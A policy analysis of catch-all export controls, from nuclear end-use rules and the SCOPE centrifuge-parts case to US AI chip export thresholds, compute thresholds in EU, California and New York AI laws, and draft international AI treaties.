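Under a pure knowledge standard, companies benefit from not finding out how their goods will be used. The United States addresses this by defining "know" broadly. Its nuclear rule, in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, uses only that word, but a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) version, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, explains that it "encompasses more than positive knowledge" and includes having reason to know. BIS can also inform a company that a particular sale needs a licence. If it does so by telephone, it must send written notice within two working days. A company that knows its goods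 are meant for a restricted nuclear use needs a licence even if BIS has not contacted it.

The NSG's catch-all control is paragraph 5 of its dual-use guidelines. Under the text the IAEA circulated in 2019, governments should require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended", wholly or partly, to help with a "nuclear explosive activity". The paragraph doesn't specify who has to know or suspect the intended use, and it leaves the details to each government's licensing practices.

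The catch-all in paragraph 5 is also narrower than the rule for listed goods. Governments should refuse a listed item if it is for a nuclear explosive or for an uninspected nuclear plant, which the guidelines define separately. Paragraph 5 mentions only the explosive. An official who wants to stop unlisted parts for a secret enrichment plant must therefore link the plant to a bomb, which is probably easy for some countries and contentious for others. The American rule avoids this problem by also covering uninspected nuclear activities, and even inspected enrichment and reprocessing plants, except in a list of exempt countries.

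### From American rules to a UN resolution

The United States had an end-use rule for nuclear exports before most other countries. In 1990 and 1991 the Bush administration's Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative applied the same idea to chemical, biological and missile programmes. According to GAO, by 1994 a nuclear-related dual-use export required a licence if the item was listed for its nuclear significance, if it was listed for another reason but was going to a nuclear user, or if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, of a prohibited nuclear use.

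Only the United States, Germany and Japan had a knowledge rule that applied to any goods at the time, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Options for Enhancing Export Controls* (1994). Germany wanted its European partners to adopt a common rule, but had apparently indicated it would accept one that applied only when a government had informed the exporter.

The EU regulation of December 1994 went slightly further. It obliged every member state to require a licence when the state had informed the exporter that goods might be intended for a prohibited use, and an exporter who was aware of such a use had to tell the authorities. Each member state could decide whether to add the suspicion standard. The current regulation, from 2021, keeps this structure.

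The NSG adopted its catch-all at a meeting in Göteborg, Sweden, in May 2004. A month earlier, the UN Security Council had passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to "take and enforce effective measures" against proliferation, including controls on exports and end users. The resolution doesn't spell out a catch-all rule, but unlike the NSG's paragraph 5, it binds countries outside the group. The NSG's own history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, lists the catch-all among the group's responses to "major non-proliferation crises". That year's crisis was the discovery that a network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had been selling enrichment technology, with one of its workshops in Malaysia.

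### The Scomi order

Khan's network agreed to supply Libya with an enrichment plant. In 2001 B.S.A. Tahir, a Dubai businessman who worked with Khan, offered an order to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an account of what followed. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million, and SCOPE sent the parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. On 4 October 2003 searchers on the ship *BBC China* in the Italian port of Taranto found five containers bound for Libya, holding about 25,000 aluminium parts of nine types in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo.

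The police argued that these were basic components with many industrial uses and that no rule binding on Malaysia covered them. They were right about Malaysian law, since the Atomic Energy Licensing Act had no provision for such components. Malaysia was also not in the NSG and had not signed an Additional Protocol, the agreement under which states give the IAEA wider access and report exports of listed nuclear equipment.

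But some of the parts were on the trigger list. It covers stationary centrifuge parts as well as rotating ones, and casings and molecular pumps, at least two of the types of part found in the containers, match entries on it. If SCOPE made them to centrifuge drawings, they were "especially designed or prepared" on any reading, and an exporter in an NSG country would have needed an ordinary trigger-list licence for them. Malaysia's most basic gap was that it had no law giving the list effect.

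The aluminium is a better example of what a catch-all is for, because only its intended use set it apart from ordinary trade. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of it from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, Bikar Metal, and the police described the metal as uncontrolled. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reports that some of the metal was already partly machined, and describes how the network arranged hundreds of tonnes for workshops in Malaysia and Switzerland.

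SCOPE maintained that it had known nothing. Its workers told reporters they thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry (Taipei Times, 2004), and the factory's manager said the same in Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*. The authorities accepted that Tahir had misled the company's executives and detained him under a law that allows detention without trial, according to Malaysiakini's *Japan's nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*. It would have been awkward for the police to conclude otherwise, since Dawn also reported that the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. Still, specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute found it difficult to confirm from photographs what the parts were for. The board thought they could fit "many industrial or home components".

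### Would a catch-all have stopped it?

A knowledge rule would probably have failed. The police concluded that only Tahir and Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer he had placed in the factory as a full-time consultant, knew about Libya. Tinner was very unlikely to apply for a licence. A court might still have held SCOPE responsible afterwards because, according to American guidance from 1993, the government can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company.

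A suspicion rule had a better chance of working. Tinner took back his drawings as soon as a part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him. He also had one consignment sent to a different Dubai company from the one named on the delivery papers. A trained compliance officer would have had good reason to ask which oil equipment needed so many thousands of parts and who would use it. It is much less clear that the staff of a small machine shop with a profitable order would have asked, or would have recognised a false answer.

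A timely warning from the government would have worked best. CIA and MI6 officers met the head of Malaysia's Special Branch on 10 November 2003, about three months after the last consignment left. Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment. If that is true, American officials may have known enough to warn Malaysia earlier but chosen to let the parts ship so they could expose more of the network. That may well have been the right decision, but it means an exporter can't count on a warning even when an intelligence agency knows about a shipment.

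Malaysia adopted a Strategic Trade Act in 2010 that covers listed goods and, where the end use is suspect, unlisted ones.

### How often governments use the rule

Official figures on catch-all controls are limited. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 487 refusals of dual-use exports in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, compared with €77.6 billion of authorised trade. It doesn't separate catch-all refusals from refusals of listed goods. EU members also approved €3.2 billion of individual licences for "other/non-listed items", about 9 percent of all individual licences by value. The category is mixed, so we can't treat the whole sum as approvals in catch-all cases, but it does suggest that officials who review unlisted goods often approve their export.

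EU members reported 270 infringements of the dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and 144 penalties, up from 122. These totals cover every kind of breach, so they are weak evidence of whether catch-all rules deter anyone.

In the United States, *Options for Enhancing Export Controls* found in 1994 that apparently no company had yet been penalised for failing to apply for a licence under the knowledge rule. That changed in 1998, when the IBM subsidiary that had sold computers to a Russian laboratory admitted it had reason to believe they would be used in weapons work. The buyer was a known weapons laboratory, which presumably made the company's state of mind much easier to prove than if the buyer had been a trading company in Dubai.

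The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) shows that sixteen of the 27 members apply the suspicion standard, including Italy, Austria, Sweden and Belgium (only in its Flemish and Walloon regions). The other eleven, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, do not. An Austrian company that merely suspects its customer must therefore apply for a licence, while a German competitor in the same position has no such duty under the EU rule until it knows more or the government contacts it.

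The rules for middlemen like Tahir also vary among members. Fifteen have extended their controls on brokers to unlisted goods, and Germany and France are again among those that have not.

The NSG does little to reduce these differences between countries. Its members must consult one another about refusals of listed goods, but for catch-all refusals, paragraph 5 only encourages them to share information. A buyer refused by one country may therefore find it easier to try another.

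### What exporters object to

American companies opposed the knowledge rule in the early 1990s. They argued that it made every exporter run an expensive programme to investigate customers and in effect forced companies "to perform intelligence services for the government". Honest companies took on legal risk, while criminal ones didn't apply. Many honest companies had never heard of the rule, so those that followed it lost business to those that didn't.

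The Commerce Department answered part of this in its guidance of December 1993. A company could take its customer's word if there were no "red flags", meaning signs that an order was odd. If there were red flags, the company had to look into them, and it couldn't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to pass on bad news. If doubts remained, it should hold the sale and tell the department. Supporters of the rule added that courts had not generally allowed unreasonable interpretations of "reason to know", a phrase used for some time in nuclear export rules and other areas of law.

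I find the reply on legal uncertainty fairly convincing for large companies.

A company with 30 staff, by contrast, may see an order of this kind only once in its history. It can ask the government for an advisory opinion, but it first has to notice that something is wrong.

Even well-trained staff would raise many false alarms, because weapons programmes place so few orders. Suppose exporters receive 100,000 orders for unlisted industrial goods, ten of them for a secret programme, and red flags appear in eight of those ten and in 1 percent of the ordinary orders. Exporters would then refer about 1,008 orders to the government, of which eight, or one in 126, would be illicit. The other two illicit orders would go unnoticed. Stopping eight may justify the delays, but almost all of the delayed customers would be innocent.

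Relying on government notices avoids most of those false alarms, but it can be unfair to exporters. Companies complained that the Commerce Department warned some exporters about a bad customer while their competitors, who had not been warned, kept selling to it. Officials admitted that this had sometimes happened and promised to do better.

The National Association of Manufacturers, an American industry group, wanted to replace the knowledge rule with one public list of every controlled product, country and buyer. Exporters would then know exactly which sales were controlled, but a front company could also see that it was listed and change its name. Publishing a name may also reveal how an intelligence agency learnt about the company, or damage an innocent business. Since 1997 the United States has published a list of some buyers, the Entity List, and kept the knowledge rule for the rest.

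### What a catch-all needs from the list

A catch-all works best as a supplement to a list. It lets officials stop an order for goods just below a listed threshold, or for a new product that no committee has discussed, without waiting years for an amendment. With a catch-all, Britain could have stopped the inverters by sending Emerson a letter, although Pakistan would then have learnt that Britain suspected it in particular.

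A catch-all control can't replace the list, because a customs officer can compare a shipment with a description or a measurement but can't see what the buyer intends. Without a list, the government would depend on exporters' suspicions and its own intelligence for every sale, including sales of the most dangerous equipment. Neither was enough at SCOPE, where a working trigger-list law would at least have given officials a reason to examine the parts before they left.

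The same would hold for an AI treaty. Governments could add an end-use rule to a limit on chips or training compute, much as American officials have done in guidance on chips used to train AI models. Such a rule could reach a developer who trains a prohibited system while staying just below the limit, but only if somebody finds out what the developer is training. If inspectors have no good way to learn this, the treaty must rely mostly on the numerical limit, and its drafters should not set a high limit in the hope that the catch-all will make up for it.

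## Export limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for exports of the fastest AI chips to China. It has changed the rules every year since. For much of that time Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has sold chips to China designed to fall just below the limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave several reasons for the controls, including China's use of advanced computing for military planning, surveillance and nuclear weapons design. Officials would review most license applications under a presumption of denial.

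### Two limits and the chips just below them

At first, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out. The speed of data exchange matters because a large training run divides the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep sharing results.

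A designer could therefore escape the control by lowering either value. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had links that ran at 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the same processing speed but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made a similar change to its newer H100 and called the result the H800. The slower links were not a great obstacle. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had used 2,048 H800s to train V3, which was then among the best models with downloadable weights.

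The 2022 rule tried to cover clusters of slower chips, which had weakened the computer speed limits of the 1990s. It required a licence for many items going into a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a machine with 100 petaflops (10<sup>17</sup> operations a second) or more of 64-bit computing within about 1,180 cubic metres. One company objected that an operator could buy a smaller machine and quietly upgrade it later. Officials replied that exporters should look at the information they had, but need not get a statement from every computer user in China.

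### Total processing performance

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Companies had also complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning, so the bureau (BIS) defined a new measure, total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

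MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and data sheets count it as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is that of the longer number in the multiplication. An H100 can do about 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers:

$$2 \times 494.5 \times 16 = 15{,}824$$

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its total processing performance (TPP) is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. This avoids the old MTOPS rating's bias towards short numbers. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. The formula ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros, which some chips can skip.

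### Why one number was not enough

A limit on TPP alone would invite buyers to use more and smaller chips, since two chips at 2,400 add up to one at 4,800. BIS therefore added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 rule worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
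| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days |

A chip with a total processing performance just under 4,800 avoided the licence requirement only if its area was more than 4,800 ÷ 5.92, or about 811 square millimetres. The largest single piece of silicon that chipmakers can print is about 858 square millimetres. A chip at 2,400 would have needed 1,500 square millimetres to avoid the notification as well, which is too large to print as one piece. The practical ceiling for a chip made from one piece of silicon was therefore 2,400.

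Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. It used the same silicon as the H100 with much of the processing power disabled, so its area stayed large and its density low. These figures come from published specifications:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
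| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

The H20 had faster memory than the H100, but TPP does not measure memory speed. That speed matters a lot for running a finished model, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. No published parameter covered the chip, so officials used their power under the catch-all rules to inform an exporter directly. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and orders. That summer the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

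### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

The density limit would also have covered many gaming chips, which are small and fast. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". It wanted to keep the control from covering more consumer products as chips improved.

Nvidia's L4 data-centre card and its RTX 4070 gaming card use the same kind of chip. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and the RTX 4070 about 1,870, and both have performance densities above 6. Under the 2023 rule, only the L4 needs a licence for export to China. It has twice the memory of the RTX 4070, but the legal difference is that Nvidia made the L4 for data centres and sells it for that use.

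The phrase "especially designed or prepared" raises the same difficulty. The word "marketed" helps because an official can check a brochure more easily than an engineer's intentions, but the manufacturer writes the brochure, and a buyer can still fill a data centre with gaming cards. BIS reduced this risk by capping the exemption at a TPP of 4,800. A gaming chip above the cap stays on the list, although the exporter can send it to China after notifying BIS. Nvidia soon released a slower version of its fastest gaming card for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

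Factories that make chips for other companies have a harder problem because they may not know how the designer will sell the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS trusts the designer, or if a trusted company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a count that in effect replaces a judgement about the chip's purpose.

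### The withdrawn diffusion rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Until then, export rules had used total processing performance (TPP) to measure individual chips. The framework added up the TPP of all the chips a country imported, and gave most countries a default allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Close allies were exempt, and China and other embargoed countries got no allocation.

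Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Formal repeal took until November 2026, and the delay seems to have left some exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for chips they received in other countries.

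### The May 2025 guidance on training

When BIS announced the withdrawal, it also published guidance applying the existing catch-all rules to chips used to train AI models. An exporter may need a licence to sell chips to a data centre even in a country that is not under an American arms embargo. This applies if the exporter knows that the data centre will train a model for a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same can apply when someone transfers chips to a new user within a country, and when an American helps with the training. A companion notice listed warning signs, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered.

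An exporter of valves has to worry about what one buyer will do with them. An exporter of AI chips sells to a data centre, which rents computing time to a customer, who trains a model, which somebody else may then use for a weapon. The model may have had no military purpose when training began. Even a careful exporter will seldom have reason to know anything about the training or the later use. The guidance is probably most useful when the customer is already notorious or an intelligence agency warns the exporter.

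### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, and that AMD could sell its MI325X. The US government would take a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Chips still need a licence, but officials now consider applications case by case if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000, so officials evidently set the limits to fit products they had already chosen.

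Nine months earlier the government had stopped sales of a chip with a TPP of 2,368. The new limit was almost nine times as high. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Technology had not advanced that far in nine months, and the change was mainly in policy.

The rule set conditions beyond a chip's technical specifications. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment. The exporter has to list remote users from China and seven other places, and show that sales to China won't delay American orders. Total exports of a product to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, China could buy up to 200,000, four times the default allocation the diffusion rule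 would have given a country.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to import a chip if it can rent one over the internet. One company pointed this out in comments on the 2022 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in 2023 that it shared the concern. BIS acted in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

The new rule requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The exporter has to find out who the customers are and how much computing they get, which a data centre's records should show. Unlike the 2025 guidance, the rule doesn't require the exporter to know what a model is for. Purpose matters only for one exemption, which covers commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

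The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted from there. Companies in those countries that are headquartered in America are exempt if exporters report the sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for many other countries and gives chip factories fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption.

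### Britain and Malaysia

The Export Control Joint Unit announced in March 2025 that Britain would change the technical parameters for the chips "most suitable for AI training", which are covered by entry PL9013a4 on its national list. Most of the other changes in the notice had been agreed in international groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. AI chips have no internationally agreed entry, so each government sets its own values and decides when to revise them.

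On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began to control exports and transit of high-performance AI chips through a directive under its 2010 Strategic Trade Act, according to a University of Liège newsletter (2025). The directive is a catch-all control covering American chips that are not on Malaysia's own control list, and it requires exporters to give 30 days' notice. It did not satisfy the US government, which still put Malaysia among the five higher-risk countries sixteen months later.

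### Have the limits worked?

The best evidence that the export limits have had an effect is that Chinese developers complained of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese factories could not quickly make up the shortfall. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas analysts thought Nvidia had sold China about a million H20s in 2024.

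Smuggling weakens the case. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s would have added about 2.2 billion TPP, nearly as much as a million H20s. The range is so wide that smuggling could have been either a minor source of China's computing power or one of the main ones. More recently, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described reports that the company Megaspeed had made deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

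The industry's main argument is that the limits helped Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but BIS had accepted in 2023 that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening. However, a loss of market share doesn't show that China has as much computing power as it would have had without the limits. If Chinese chips are slower and scarcer, the limits may have held back Chinese AI for some years while also building up an industry that will make later limits less effective.

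Nobody can properly measure the effect of the export limits, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. The limits also changed over time. For the first year, China could legally buy the H800, so that year provides little evidence of how a stricter limit would have worked.

### What a treaty would need beyond this

The American experience shows that officials can define AI chips precisely enough to license them, and that manufacturers will design chips around whatever definition officials choose. It provides much less evidence about verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that chip controls depend on somebody being able to check how buyers use the chips, detect diversion through other countries and prevent access through the cloud, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities. The 2026 conditions on testing and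 remote users help somewhat, but they rely heavily on what exporters and customers report.

An export rule also applies only when chips, or access to them, pass to someone abroad. It doesn't limit American companies' own computing or count the chips that Huawei makes for Chinese buyers. A treaty limiting AI development would have to cover domestic production and the chips each country already has.

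Export limits also differ in aim from a treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI. The January 2026 rule was partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. An export limit can achieve that even if both countries' capabilities grow quickly, but the treaty would have failed in that case.

BIS can change a threshold without asking China and make the change effective on the day of publication. In 2022, it justified acting quickly by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Treaty negotiations would give everyone similar warning, so the parties would need to agree early on how to count chips bought during the talks.

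## Compute thresholds in AI laws and draft treaties

AI laws and several draft treaties count the operations used to train a model, whereas export rules for AI chips measure chip speed.

As of December 2026, laws with compute thresholds apply in the EU and California, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws don't cap the computation developers may use, but they require any developer who crosses the threshold to test, report and disclose. The draft treaties would prohibit training above limits that range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a factor of 1,000.

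### The EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, delaying the duties for many high-risk systems among other changes, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the threshold did not change.

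A company that puts such a model on the EU market has to evaluate it, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They are not binding, but the Commission will follow them in enforcing the act. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts.

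The company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so doesn't belong in this class, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. The 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold therefore mainly determines who bears the burden of proof, unlike the nuclear trigger-list thresholds.

The Commission also sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, above which it normally treats a model as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because it performs just one task.

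### What counts as training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 10 percent below the EU threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> even if the developer followed the guidelines.

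Suppose the developer then uses another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. The total rises to 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, over the threshold. The EU counts all computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters, including fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data. It also counts computation used to generate private training data with another model, even if the developer later discards that data.

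Developers can leave out computation spent on safety tests, failed experiments and training separate models that score the main model's answers. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. This could leave a significant gap, because a company might train a parent with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, keep it for research, and sell a smaller model whose own count is 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The smaller model would be under the threshold even though its parent was well over it, and the Commission would have to designate it on other grounds.

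A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. Under a literal reading, three companies could each add 30 percent of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them crossing the threshold. But the Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could treat such a case differently.

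### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't lower the total by doing some of the arithmetic in integers.

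Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists developers' main duties, which are to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that catastrophic risk means, among other things, death or serious injury to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

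New York's RAISE Act is similar. Its original version, from December 2025, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. An amendment in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and presumably kept that figure. Davis Polk, a law firm, says the act requires developers to publish risk-management documents, file disclosures and report safety incidents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

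Both states reserve some duties for large developers. New York first defined these developers by compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that the amendment replaced this with California's test of annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test is easy to check and exempts start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

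### Four draft treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set compute thresholds:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).
- *Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.
- *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.
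- *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

The figures for Scher and colleagues match their draft, and the others are as Koopmanschap and Barten give them.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed prohibited above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
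| Al Ramiah | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The proposals differ in the restrictions they impose as well as in their thresholds. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need a licence under Miotti's or Aguirre's proposal, and could not go ahead under the other two. In the EU today, the same developer must notify the Commission and manage the risks.

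Miotti and Aguirre would both prohibit training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but their limits on computing speed differ by a factor of ten. If the speed limits apply to training clusters, a cluster at Aguirre's limit, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would take about 290 days to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A cluster at Miotti's limit would take almost eight years, so in practice that speed limit would stop most developers long before the limit on total compute did.

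### The draft by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed of the four comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto decisions made by its technical body.

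The draft would let anyone train a model below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, data and a compute estimate in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

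*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, set the same limits but counted 30 days of silence as approval. The later draft is much stricter in the middle band because either country could block a run by doing nothing.

The draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues intended it for models that predate the agreement. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in mid-2025, and anybody can download many of these. Governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but they might be able to prevent large improvements. The EU threshold for modifications is a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, that is about 170 times the draft's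 limit.

The draft applies its limits to each training run, and its articles on definitions and training have no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. A developer could therefore try to split a large run into many runs of just under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, much as a buyer of heavy water could split its orders if nobody added them up. Inspectors might argue that the smaller runs were one run. The EU and California avoid this dispute by counting compute cumulatively.

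Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers could use only methods on a "whitelist" kept by the technical body. This reverses the approach of a nuclear trigger list, which specifies what needs control and leaves everything else alone. A whitelist suits a field where nobody can describe the next dangerous method in advance, but harmless new techniques would also have to wait for approval. Scher and colleagues also want the whitelist to expose illegal research, since a method that didn't exist before the agreement would show that someone had done such research.

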